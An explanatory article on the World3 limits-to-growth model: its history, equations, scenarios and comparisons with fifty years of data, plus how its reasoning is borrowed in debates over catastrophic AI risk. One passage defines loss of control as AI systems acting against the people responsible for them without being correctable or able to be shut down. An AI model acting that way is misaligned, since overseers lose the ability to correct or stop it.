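# Limits-to-growth models and their use in arguments about catastrophic risk from technology

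## Exponential growth, finite stocks and the 1972 report

A limits-to-growth model is a computer model of the world's population and economy in which growth uses up finite resources, such as ore or farmland, or exhausts the finite capacity of air and rivers to absorb waste. The best known is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote in the early 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used World3 to argue that if population and industry kept growing as they had been, growth would stop within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden fall. It became one of the best-selling and most criticised books about the future. People now invoke its argument or its reputation in debates about technologies that might do great harm, especially artificial intelligence (AI).

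### The Club of Rome and the MIT team

The Club of Rome, which commissioned the work, is an association of scientists, industrialists and officials. Its founders were Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who worked with Fiat, and Alexander King, a British scientist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In April 1968 Peccei brought about thirty people to the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome to discuss the state of the world. According to the Club's own history, *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the meeting broke down in technical and semantic disputes, and the Club began afterwards in a conversation at Peccei's home.

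The Club's members believed that poverty, pollution, inflation and urban sprawl were a single set of connected problems, which they called the "problematique", and that governments failed because they dealt with each problem separately. They therefore wanted a model that covered all of them. They first approached the systems analyst Hasan Özbekhan, but this did not produce a model. In 1970 the Club turned to Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who had developed system dynamics, a method of simulating how the parts of a system affect one another over time. Forrester published his prototype, World2, in his book *World Dynamics* in 1971. With a grant from the Volkswagen Foundation, a team of seventeen under Dennis Meadows, then a young assistant professor, developed it into World3. Dennis and Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens then wrote the book for general readers.

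World3 simulates population, food production, industrial capital, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Meadows and colleagues concluded from it that if the trends of the time continued, the likely outcome was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". They also concluded that people could still change those trends and settle into a stable state that met everyone's basic needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances. They insisted that the model's output was not a prediction, but many readers took it for one.

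Critics objected to the book before it was published. In 1971 a draft went to about forty readers, most of them Club members, and the team presented its findings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro. Critics complained that the model lumped too much together, underestimated technology and the amount of undiscovered ore, and left out social change. ("Man is no mere biocybernetic device," as the chairman of the Moscow meeting put it.) In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club's executive committee admitted that the model omitted social change. It argued that technology and undiscovered ore would probably postpone the crisis without preventing it, although a few more decades might give people time to find remedies. Much of the later dispute is about how much a postponement is worth, especially if one postponement can follow another.

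The book came out in March 1972 and sold, by the usual estimate, 30 million copies in about 30 languages. The oil crisis of 1973 increased public interest. Most economists were hostile. Peter Passell and two co-authors called it "an empty and misleading work" in the *New York Times* in April 1972, and a group at the University of Sussex concluded in 1973 that the results depended on a few unduly pessimistic assumptions. A team in Argentina led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera objected for a different reason. They argued that the catastrophe had already happened for the two-thirds of humanity who lived in poverty, and that the limits that mattered were political.

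### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period, so the amount added rises each time. A $100 savings deposit at 7 percent annual interest earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and a little over $8 in the third. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693.) At 7 percent, the deposit doubles in about ten years. World industrial output was growing at about that rate in the mid-1960s. World population, 3.6 billion in 1970, was growing at 2.1 percent, for a doubling time of 33 years.

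Exponential growth can be slow. At 0.1 percent a year, a quantity takes about 700 years to double. Exponential growth becomes a problem near a limit. Meadows and colleagues retold a French children's riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29. On day 25 it covers only about 3 percent, so someone inspecting the pond that day could reasonably conclude that there was no hurry.

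The lily pond riddle is useful for teaching but slightly unfair, because the pond has a fixed, visible edge and the lily's growth never slows. Anyone applying the riddle to copper or oil has to establish both conditions separately.

### How long a reserve lasts

The usual estimate of how long a mineral will last is the static index, *s*, which is known reserves divided by current yearly use. Around 1970, the world's known chromium reserves were 775 million metric tons and it mined 1.85 million tons a year, so *s* was about 420 years.

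But chromium use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. If use starts at *C* per year and grows continuously at rate *r*, the total used after *y* years is *C*(e^(*ry*) − 1)/*r*. Set that equal to the reserve, solve for *y*, and the result is what Meadows and colleagues called the exponential index:

*y* = ln(1 + *r·s*) / *r*

For chromium, *r·s* is 0.026 × 420, or 10.92. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives about 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years, compared with 420 years at constant consumption.

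They did this for nineteen resources, and then again on the assumption that new discoveries would multiply the known reserve by five. Some of their results, in years:

| Resource | Growth in use (% a year) | Static index | Exponential index | Exponential index, five times the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1 | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 2.6 | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 48 |
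| Petroleum | 3.9 | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 4.1 | 11 | 9 | 29 |

As the last column shows, five times as much chromium would last only 59 years longer. Once *r·s* is large, the lifetime grows with the logarithm of the reserve, so each doubling of the reserve adds about one doubling time of use, which is 27 years for chromium, no matter how many tons the doubling contains. This is why *The Limits to Growth* could maintain that precise figures for the earth's limits hardly matter as long as growth is exponential.

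But the same formula is very sensitive to *r*. The original chromium reserve lasts 165 years if use grows at 1 percent a year, and 420 years if use stays flat. So the argument depends much more on the assumption that use will keep growing at its recent rate than on any fact of geology. Whether use keeps growing depends on prices, what buyers want and what substitutes they can get.

Meadows and colleagues knew this and also ran a more detailed model of a chromium-like resource. In that model, mining technology improves for a while, then costs rise as the ore gets poorer, and buyers economise or switch to other metals. Use rises, peaks and declines. After 125 years mining has nearly stopped, with about 5 percent of the original supply left and too expensive to extract. Doubling the initial reserve extends the 125 years to 145. This model is more believable than the bare formula. It includes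 the price rises and substitution that economists accused the report of neglecting, though only for one resource and with a pace of technical advance that the modellers chose.

The reserve figure also understates how much ore exists. A known reserve is ore that has been located and can be mined at a profit with present methods and prices. It leaves out undiscovered ore and known deposits that are too poor or too deep to mine profitably. Exploration costs money, and a mining company has little reason to spend it on ore it will not touch for fifty years, so a healthy industry can normally have only a few decades of reserves. Gold's 11 years in the table reflected how much ore miners had found it worthwhile to locate. *The Limits to Growth* allowed for discovery in its fivefold column and warned that real availability would depend on much more than either index could express. Both supporters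 and opponents later quoted the indices as the dates on which the world would run out.

### Stocks, flows and delay

A reserve is like the water in a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. Mining drains it, while discovery and better methods refill it. In system dynamics, the accumulated quantity is a stock, and the rates at which it fills and drains are flows. A stock stays constant when inflow equals outflow, however large or small the two are.

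A feedback loop is a causal circle in which a change comes back to act on itself. A negative loop works against the change and steadies the system, as when someone running a bath turns the tap down as the water rises. A positive loop strengthens the change, as when interest in a savings account earns more interest. Any quantity that grows exponentially is driven by a positive loop. The two main positive loops in World3 are births, since more people have more children, and investment, since factories help to make more factories.

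In an essay on *places to intervene in a system*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, Donella Meadows described how a delay can make a system oscillate. She was showering on the fourth floor of an old London hotel whose water heater was in the basement. The water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so each correction suited the water of a minute earlier, and the shower went from too hot to too cold and back to too hot. A full bathtub would have evened out the swings.

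A similar delay causes harm with the pesticide DDT, which passes through air, sea and plankton before it reaches fish. Meadows and colleagues simulated a world that began to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped in 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began, and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. In this simulation, a government that waited for visible damage before acting would already be committed to many years of worse damage. When the feedback loop that should restrain a fast-growing quantity contains such a delay, the quantity can exceed the level the system can sustain before anything checks it. This is called overshoot, and it causes the declines in World3.

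### From resources to technological risk

The 1972 book describes technology mainly as a remedy that many people were counting on too heavily, whereas in the arguments that borrow from it today, technology is often the danger. Several terms in those arguments need defining. A catastrophic risk is a risk of global harm, such as the death of a large part of humanity or the breakdown of the institutions that keep it alive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Loss of control over AI would be a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct the systems or shut them down.

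Collapse in World3 is a fast, unplanned fall in population and industrial output. This is a catastrophe but not extinction, and whether it would count as existential depends on whether the survivors could recover. Meadows and colleagues expected the survivors to have very little left to build with, but World3 provides no evidence about recovery, because they regarded each run as valid only until growth ends and collapse begins.

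Reasoning about resource limits enters the debate over technology in four ways, and they pull in different directions.

Some people use limits-to-growth reasoning to argue that technology faces physical ceilings. Computers and factories need matter and energy, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever the fuel, so no physical activity can grow forever on one planet. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how far off the ceiling is or whether a technology could cause its worst harm well below it.

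A nearer-term and more testable claim is that AI progress will slow in the next few years because AI will run short of inputs such as electricity, advanced chips or training text. People who make this claim often mean it as reassurance. Like the chromium calculation, it involves a stock, a rate of use and a date, and it raises the same questions about how fixed the stock is and how long the growth will last.

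The warning by analogy borrows the idea of overshoot and does not depend on a shortage of anything. In this argument, capabilities grow quickly, evidence of danger comes late, and institutions respond later still, so society passes a safe level before noticing it. People who make this argument often use climate change as the familiar case instead of World3. The strength of the warning depends on whether AI development contains the feedback loops and delays that cause overshoot in World3.

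Others cite the 1972 report as a reason to distrust warnings. They argue that it predicted the end of growth, that growth continued, and that predictions of disaster from AI deserve the same skepticism. This argument requires a fair account of what Meadows and colleagues forecast and how it turned out, and a reason to think that a warning about copper and farmland is evidence about the reliability of warnings about AI.

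## How World3 produces overshoot and collapse

World3 simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 as a single unit, without countries or trade. The economist Warren Sanderson counted 149 equations and tables in the model in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions* (1992). A few of them are enough to explain why growth in the model usually ends in decline.

### The five sectors

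The population sector has four age groups, because a young population keeps growing for decades after families get smaller. Births depend on how many children people want and how well they can avoid having more. People want fewer children as they get richer, after a delay that the modellers set at 20 years. Deaths depend on food, health care, crowding and pollution.

Industrial output is proportional to industrial capital, which means factories and machines. The number of workers hardly affects output, because the modellers assumed there would always be unemployed people to hire. Some of the capital has to be used in mines and oil fields before the rest can make anything. People consume 43 percent of industrial output, and the other 57 percent is invested in farming, services and new industrial capital. When food per person falls short of what people want, farming gets a larger share of the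 investment, and industry gets whatever is left.

World3 starts in 1900 with 0.9 billion hectares of arable land, and farmers can clear another 2.3 billion. Fertiliser and machinery can raise yields to at most seven times the 1900 average. But intensive farming erodes the soil, growing cities take land out of cultivation, and pollution makes the remaining land less fertile.

World3 treats nonrenewable resources as a single stock of a trillion tons, which represents every fuel and metal. This is optimistic in assuming that any resource can replace any other at no cost, so that a shortage of copper alone cannot stop growth, but pessimistic in assuming that nothing else can replace the stock as a whole. The model also treats persistent pollution as a single stock, which represents long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury, stable pesticides and radioactive waste.

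Two positive loops, births and investment, drive growth. Several negative loops oppose them. More people means less food for each, which raises the death rate, and more industry uses up resources, which makes the remaining ones more expensive to extract. The model also contains some harmful positive loops. In one that Sanderson pointed out, pollution lowers crop yields, farmers compensate with more machinery and chemicals, and these add to the pollution.

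### How depletion stops growth

Let *K* be industrial capital and *f* the share of it that works at obtaining resources. Yearly industrial output *Y* is then

*Y* = *K*(1 − *f*) / 3

It takes three dollars of capital to make a dollar's worth of goods a year, and capital that is busy extracting resources makes none. A share *s* of output goes into new industrial capital, while old capital wears out over an average of 14 years:

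d*K*/d*t* = *sY* − *K*/14

Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital:

*g* = *s*(1 − *f*)/3 − 1/14

The last term is 7.1 percent a year, which industry has to replace merely to stand still. If *s* is 0.35, the results are:

| Share of capital needed for resources (*f*) | Growth of capital (% a year) | Yearly output from $100 of capital |
|---|---|---|
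| 0.05 | 3.9 | $31.70 |
| 0.20 | 2.2 | $26.70 |
| 0.39 | 0.0 | $20.30 |
| 0.50 | −1.3 | $16.70 |
| 0.70 | −3.6 | $10.00 |

At 3.9 percent a year, capital doubles about every 18 years. It stops growing when mines and wells use about 39 percent of it. Its later decline is slow, at 1.3 percent a year, but output falls much further. As the share used by mines and wells, *f*, rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the same amount of capital produces 47 percent less output, because more of it is used to supply resources to the rest. For the same reason, output peaks while capital is still growing.

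The model's documentation supports most of these numbers. WorldDynamics, a version of World3 in the programming language Julia, gives both equations, with page references to *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, the MIT team's 1974 technical report. The full output equation also includes the fraction of capital in use, which matters only when there are too few workers. The ratio of 3, the lifetime of 14 years and the 43 percent for consumption appear in Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, which documents a translation of the model's 2004 version.

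Industry's share of output, taken here as 0.35, changes during a run because it depends on the shares that go to farming, services and consumption, according to Wolfram's *FIOA_Ind*. A value of 0.35 leaves 22 percent of output for investment in farms and services and gives a growth rate close to the historical one. World3 starts in 1900 with $210 billion of industrial capital, which produces about $66 billion of goods a year when *f* is 0.05. Its figure for annual output in 1970 is $790 billion, which implies average growth of 3.5 percent a year.

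If food runs short and farming takes another ten percentage points of output, *s* falls to 0.25. Capital then grows by only 0.8 percent a year even when resources are cheap, and it stops growing when *f* reaches 0.14. A food shortage therefore leaves the economy much less able to bear a rise in resource costs. This result depends on the rule that industry gets whatever output is left over. In 1982 Donella Meadows listed that rule and the constant ratio of capital to output among the structural assumptions in World3 she considered most dubious.

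The modellers set *f* with a table based only on the fraction of the original resource stock that remains. It is low while resources are plentiful and reaches 1 when they are gone. An economy that learned to make its goods with a quarter of the metal would delay the rise in *f*, but once the stock had run down, it would have to devote the same share of its capital to extraction as a wasteful economy would.

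### How pollution stops growth

Industry and farming emit persistent pollution as they use resources and chemicals. The pollution takes 20 years to reach the places where it does harm. Natural processes then break it down, removing half of it in a year and a half at 1970 pollution levels. But the modellers assumed that these processes slow down as pollution accumulates, so the more pollution there is, the longer each unit lasts. This is another positive feedback loop that can end in collapse.

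In the model, pollution makes farmland less fertile and shortens lives. Meadows and colleagues had almost no global data on how much pollution shortens lives, but argued that leaving the effect out would be a worse error than guessing its size. They tried several curves and found that the choice hardly changed the model's overall behaviour. They settled on one in which pollution at ten times its 1970 level barely lowers life expectancy, while a hundred times that level lowers it greatly.

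Emissions keep growing during the 20-year delay between emission and harm. If they grow by 3.9 percent a year, they are 2.2 times as high by the time a given year's pollution begins to do harm. Even if emissions stopped then, pollution already released would continue to take effect for another 20 years, in larger amounts each year.

### Growth, a limit and a delay

Overshoot of this kind needs growth, a limit to exceed and a delay in responding to it. If people see the limit coming and respond at once, growth can level off beneath it. If nothing is growing, a delay does little harm, because conditions change little before the response takes effect.

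Meadows and colleagues compared the world to a car whose blindfolded driver steers by a passenger's instructions, which lengthens the delay between seeing the road and reacting to it. The driver can manage at a low enough speed, but will crash if he drives at normal speed or keeps accelerating.

If a quantity keeps growing at a rate *r* for *T* years after it passes its limit, it reaches e^(*rT*) times the limit. With a delay of 20 years, it exceeds the limit by 22 percent if it grows 1 percent a year, and by 123 percent if it grows 4 percent a year. Only the product of *r* and *T* matters, so halving the delay reduces the overshoot as much as halving the growth rate.

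Overshoot can end in collapse if a population damages its environment while exceeding what that environment can support. Without such damage, the population may fall back to the supportable level and stay there, or swing above and below it. Deer without predators often overgraze their range until the soil erodes, and the range then supports fewer deer than before. In World3, soil erosion, the loss of soil fertility and the slower breakdown of pollution similarly reduce the world's capacity to support people, so population and output fall below the level at which they could once have stayed.

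Nonrenewable resources fit this account less well. No rate of mining can be sustained forever, as a fishery's catch can, because every ton comes out of a fixed stock. Sanderson pointed out that World3 eventually collapses even if population and income stay constant, though possibly not until after 2100. For these resources, "overshoot" means that industry has grown too large for the shrinking stock to supply it cheaply.

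The delay also differs in kind, because it comes from costs and investment decisions rather than a 20-year physical lag between mine and factory. Extraction costs stay low until much of the stock is gone, and investors in the model never look ahead. They keep building factories that will last 14 years without considering what resources will cost in year ten. Economists objected that real investors respond to prices sooner.

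### The standard run and doubled resources

The standard run, now usually called business as usual (BAU), assumes that values and institutions keep working as they did from 1900 to 1970. Over those seventy years, population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, and industry, food and services grow exponentially. About 95 percent of the original resources remain in 1970, but they then decline quickly. Extraction takes more and more capital, until investment can no longer replace what wears out. Industrial output falls, and food production falls with it because farming has come to depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel from industry.

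Population keeps rising for a while because the many young people of the growth years are having children and ideas about family size change slowly. Then the death rate rises because food and health care are scarce. In the technical report's version of the run, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015, population peaks at 7 billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level.

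Meadows and colleagues deliberately left the vertical scales off the book's graphs and wrote that the exact timing was not meaningful. They compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown into the air will rise, slow down and fall, without calculating how high it will go. They stood by only an outer limit, that growth would end within a hundred years if nothing major changed.

Because the standard run might have had the resource stock wrong, the modelers doubled it in another run (BAU2). Growth then lasts somewhat longer before pollution ends it. Doubling the stock helps so little because resource use grows exponentially. The standard run assumes that resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grew by 3.9 percent a year, they would last about 61 years (the exponential index), and twice as much would last about 77. But in those 16 extra years, an industry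 growing at the same rate would nearly double, and so would its emissions if it did not become any cleaner. The extra resources therefore allow the growth that causes the pollution crisis.

The doubled-resources run differs slightly between versions of World3. WorldDynamics reproduces the 1974 version by changing only the initial stock. The 2004 version, as Wolfram documents it, adds a second favourable assumption, that extraction becomes cheaper from 2002, so *f* stays at 0.05 until only a fifth of the doubled stock remains.

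### Adding one technology after another

Meadows and colleagues then added more of the improvements that technological optimists hoped for, one after another, each starting in 1975. They considered most of these improvements more generous than was realistic.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
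| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control in place of the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Both higher yields and perfect birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

Growth ends before 2100 in all of these runs. Solving one problem can also make the outcome worse. When recycling is added to the doubled stock, resources never run short and population reaches about the same peak as before, but it then falls more suddenly and to a lower level. The run that combines all the technologies is an early version of the scenario that later comparisons call comprehensive technology (CT).

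In the run with doubled crop yields, food is no longer scarce, so investment does not have to shift from industry to farming, and industry grows rapidly. World industrial output per person briefly comes close to the American level of 1970. Each unit of output causes only a quarter as much pollution as before, but output soon quadruples, so total pollution returns to its original level.

### Why another limit takes over

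The main reason is that every technology run leaves the two positive feedback loops unchanged. Whenever an improvement removes an obstacle, people have more surviving children and industry reinvests its gains, so the economy grows until it meets the next obstacle. Meadows and colleagues wrote that all the runs shared an unspoken assumption that population and capital should grow until some natural limit stops them. They thought this accurately described how societies behaved, and gave the example of whalers, who kept overcoming the scarcity of whales with more powerful ships and wiped out one species after another.

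A second assumption, which gets less attention in the book but matters about as much, is that technologies arrive as one-time improvements while growth continues to compound. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, two doublings of industrial output bring emissions back to their original level, which takes 36 years at 3.9 percent annual growth. If pollution per unit of output instead fell by 3.9 percent every year, total emissions would stay constant however large industry became. None of the technology runs in the 1972 book includes this kind of continuing improvement. Much of the later argument between the economists and the modellers was about whether real industries could sustain it for a century.

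The MIT team maintained that the numbers in World3 mattered less than its structure of feedback loops. They wrote that large changes in the data might alter the date of a collapse but generally would not prevent it. But Sanderson considered the model extremely sensitive to its parameters, especially those for technical change, and cited a September 1972 draft of the team's technical report. In it, the team acknowledged that some sets of parameters let population and capital grow through 2100, though they added that finite limits would still cause a decline later, from a higher peak.

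If a limit is fixed and growth never stops, growth must eventually reach the limit, whatever numbers the model uses. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1982), in *Major Global Modeling Studies*, observed that World3's basic assumptions excluded continuous growth from the start. But this gives no reason to expect growth to reach the limit in the twenty-first century rather than the twenty-fifth. The timing depends on World3's estimates of how large the limits are and how quickly technology can move them, which are the least certain numbers in the model.

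### Stabilization

Since the technologies alone did not prevent collapse, Meadows and colleagues tried weakening the positive feedback loops. They first set births equal to deaths from 1975, a rule they called "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated". Population stayed constant, but industry grew faster than before until it ran out of resources. Stopping the growth of capital while letting population rise did not work either. When they stopped population growth in 1975 and capital growth in 1985, there was no severe collapse, but after a period of stability, resource shortages slowly reduced output.

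So they combined the limits on growth with the technologies. In the most stable run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment in industry only replaces what wears out. Per unit of output, industry uses a quarter as much of the resource as in 1970, and industry and farming emit a quarter as much pollution. People spend more of their income on services and less on manufactured goods. Capital goes into growing enough food for everyone, even where this is unprofitable, farmers protect their soil, and machines last longer.

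The resulting population is slightly larger than that of the early 1970s, with more than twice as much food per person and an average lifetime of nearly 70 years. Average income is about $1,800 a year, roughly the European average at the time and half the American average. Resources still run down, but slowly enough for industry to adapt.

The team knew that no government could make births equal deaths overnight, so they ran a milder version in which couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control, and industrial output per person stays at about its 1975 level. Because so many people were young in 1975, population keeps growing until about 2050, when it levels off at about 6 billion. At that population, everyone is poorer than in the stricter run, though still better off than the average person of the early 1970s. The scenario that people now call stabilized world (SW)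 comes from this milder run.

If the same policies begin in 2000 instead of 1975, population and industry reach much higher levels, pollution is worse, and resources become severely depleted despite the policies. During the 25-year delay, the world uses about as much of its resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 had it acted in 1975. This is the best argument for acting early that can be drawn from the model. It doesn't depend on knowing the exact date of a collapse, but it does assume that resource use keeps growing during the delay.

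This shows only that a stable state is possible within World3. The model leaves out politics, including how anyone would get billions of people to agree to these policies.

### Versions of the model

Forrester developed World2 from World1, which he wrote in June and July 1970 to show the Club of Rome what his method could do. The MIT team revised World3 in 1991 for a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, but Sanderson found that version virtually the same as the original. They changed it more for *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004), adding measures of human welfare and ecological footprint.

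They also changed how technology works. In the newer scenarios, people respond to problems such as pollution above a desired level by developing better technology, which takes about 20 years. This technology also has a cost. According to Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment*, pollution control, higher yields and more efficient resource use can all change the amount of capital that industry needs for each dollar of output. If that amount rose from three dollars to four, with *s* still at 0.35, capital would grow by 1.2 percent a year at *f* = 0.05 instead of 3.9 percent, and it would stop growing when *f* reached 0.18. Such an economy could avoid a pollution crisis but still stagnate because of what it spent to do so.

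The four labels used today match scenarios from the 2004 edition, as listed in Wolfram's *World3*. BAU is Scenario 1 and BAU2 is Scenario 2. CT is Scenario 6, which combines abundant resources with pollution control, higher yields, erosion protection and more efficient resource use. SW is Scenario 9, which adds birth control and stable industrial output to these. The 1972 runs share the same general logic but differ in detail, so a comparison with data has to specify which edition it uses.

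Anyone with a computer can now repeat the runs. Besides the Julia version, pyworld3's *The World3 model revisited in Python* provides one whose standard run agrees well with the original printed graph. The translation that Wolfram documents gives slightly different results from the 2004 book, partly because the original program rounded many of its figures. These checks confirm that the equations behave as the MIT team reported, but they don't test whether the model matches the world. Other researchers have since compared the scenarios with decades of data and, in 2023, recalibrated the model.

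## Scenario or prediction: comparing World3 with fifty years of data

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, usually by some date. "World industrial output will peak before 2020" is a prediction, and it is false if output is still rising in 2021. A conditional forecast adds a condition, as in "output will peak before 2020 if the world keeps using resources as it did until 1970." To refute it, a critic has to show that the condition held and output still didn't peak by then. If people changed how they used resources, the forecast remains untested.

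A scenario describes what would follow if its stated assumptions were true, so nothing that happens can make it false. Data can still show that the world isn't following a particular scenario. They can also count against the model that produced it, if the model's outputs are wrong even when its inputs are right.

### What the 1972 report said

The graphs in *The Limits to Growth* are scenarios. Meadows and colleagues called them predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word" (quoted in Turner 2008, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*). But the book's first conclusion, that growth would end within a hundred years if nothing changed, is a conditional forecast. The book also describes a sudden decline as the "most probable result", which suggests a view about the future. The forecast period runs until 2072, so it has not yet expired.

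The name "standard run" also encourages people to read it as a prediction, because it suggests what will happen unless someone intervenes. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) argues that World3 was an illustrative model that its makers presented as something more scientific, so critics could attack it as a failed predictive model. Dennis Meadows sometimes defended it as if it were a forecasting model. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reports that when critics objected that the pollution equations rested on opinion, he replied that the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. That fit is weak evidence, since the team had calibrated the model to those same years.

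Readers who took the book as a warning about what would probably happen were not misreading it. But the common claim that it predicted exhaustion or collapse by 2000 is a misreading, because the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run in the book.

Turner traced several versions of the claim. Passell and his co-authors wrote in their 1972 review that the report had said the world would exhaust its silver, tungsten and mercury within 40 years. The report had taken those figures from the US Bureau of Mines. They also wrote that every simulation ended in collapse, although the stabilized runs don't. In 2001 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of environmental forecasts, quoted the exponential index for known reserves and ignored the neighbouring column for five times those reserves. The United Nations Environment Programme wrote in 2002 that the report had concluded the world would collapse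 by 2000. A 2001 book on sustainable development claimed that such models showed the extinction of humanity and most other life by about 2195, although World3's runs stop in 2100 and none shows extinction.

People who dismiss warnings about AI by citing the report as a failed prophecy often rely on one of these versions. The report did not make the prediction that failed, but judging the forecast it did make requires comparing it with the data.

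### The first thirty years

Turner, a scientist at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He used the eight variables in the book's graphs and scaled most of the data to equal the model's value in 1970. He calculated how far each run was from the data in 2000, in level and in rate of change. Because the model and the data were rough, he allowed errors of up to 20 percent in level and 50 percent in rate of change. The table gives his results as percentages, which are positive where the model was too high.

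| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | Standard run: rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 | −15 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Resources left | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 | 80 to 415 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 | 25 to 470 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 | −30 |
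| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 | 80 |

The standard run fits the levels best overall, and Turner concluded that the world was on a path like that run's, which ends in collapse around the middle of this century. He acknowledged that the comparison tested the scenarios as much as the model. But he argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would cause mismatches elsewhere through its feedback loops, so such a broad match was some evidence that the model was sound.

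World3's standard run gets population exactly right, but its birth rate and death rate are both too high, and the two errors cancel out. Its rates of change match the data much less closely than its levels do, missing by more than 50 percent for the death rate, resources, pollution and some measures of services.

When everything is growing, it is easy for a forecast to match the level of a variable. If someone in 1970 had assumed that the world's population of 3.6 billion would keep growing by 2.1 percent a year, they would have predicted 6.7 billion people in 2000. That is about 10 percent above the actual 6.1 billion and well within Turner's limit of 20 percent. The forecast would have failed on the rate of change, because it implied an increase of about 140 million people a year by 2000, when the actual increase was about 80 million. Turner did not test World3 against such an extrapolation,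 so his comparison can't show how much the feedback loops contributed to the fit.

In his 2012 and 2014 updates, the standard run was again the closest to the data. According to a later count, the standard run fit best for six variables in the 2014 update, comprehensive technology for three and stabilized world for one.

### The comparison with data to the late 2010s

That count comes from *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised. Branderhorst now publishes as Gaya Herrington, and people usually cite the 2021 article version under that name. She used the 2004 edition of World3 and four scenarios: BAU, BAU2 (the same with doubled resources), CT (comprehensive technology) and SW (stabilized world). She added human welfare and ecological footprint to Turner's eight variables. Most of her data ran to 2016, 2017 or 2018.

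Let *M* be the model's value and *O* the observed one, at the latest date *t* and five years earlier. She calculated:

- value difference: (*M*ₜ − *O*ₜ) / *O*ₜ
- rate-of-change difference: [(*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₅) − (*O*ₜ − *O*ₜ₋₅)] / (*O*ₜ − *O*ₜ₋₅)
- normalized root mean square deviation: √(mean of (*M* − *O*)²) / (mean of *O*)

The last of these is the typical size of the model's error over the whole period, as a share of the average observed value. Her limits were 20, 50 and 20 percent. For each variable, she credited the closest scenario if it met the limits for at least one data series. If scenarios tied, she credited each of them. CT was closest for seven variables, BAU2 for six, BAU for four and SW for three. No scenario met the limits for the other two variables.

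CT and BAU2 lead only slightly, and one point for each depends on Branderhorst's judgement. Their rates of change for industrial output per person were off by 62 and 64 percent, but she counted them because their levels fitted well. She warned that a few more years of data could overturn the ranking.

Her rate-of-change figures are more informative than the count. A difference below −100 percent means that the model and the world were moving in opposite directions. For food per person, the four scenarios range from −162 to −230 percent, so food was declining in all of them while the real supply was still growing. The exact numbers mean little, because the food data ended in 2013 and she compared them with the model's values for 2015. For industrial output, BAU scored −90 percent on one measure and −123 percent on the other. Output per person in BAU had almost stopped growing or begun to fall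 while real output per person kept rising, which is evidence against BAU, or at least against its timing.

Branderhorst also repeated the comparison with the 1972 runs. The standard run was now closest for only three variables, and CT for four. In 2000, the standard run had 5 to 25 percent less of its resources left than Turner estimated for the real world. By the late 2010s, the shortfall was 27 to 45 percent, though partly on different measures. Because depletion ends growth in the standard run, this mismatch is the most damaging.

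### Why a good fit to growth says little about decline

Branderhorst could not tell whether the data fit BAU2 or CT better, because the two scenarios had barely diverged by 2020. BAU2 ends in collapse, while CT ends in a moderate decline.

This divergence comes late because, in the 1972 version of World3, obtaining resources takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone. When a quarter is left, it takes 60 percent. A world with a trillion tons of resources and a world with two trillion therefore have the same industry, food supply and population until the smaller stock is nearly half gone. Until then, they differ only in the fraction of the stock that remains, which nobody can calculate without knowing the initial stock.

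Pollution also does little harm in World3 during the years of growth. In the standard run, it reaches about three times its 1970 level around 2000, which shortens lives by about 0.2 percent. At forty times the 1970 level, it shortens them by 10 percent. We can therefore learn almost nothing from data from the years of growth about how large the resource limit is or how much harm heavy pollution does, though in World3 these two things determine when the decline comes and how bad it is.

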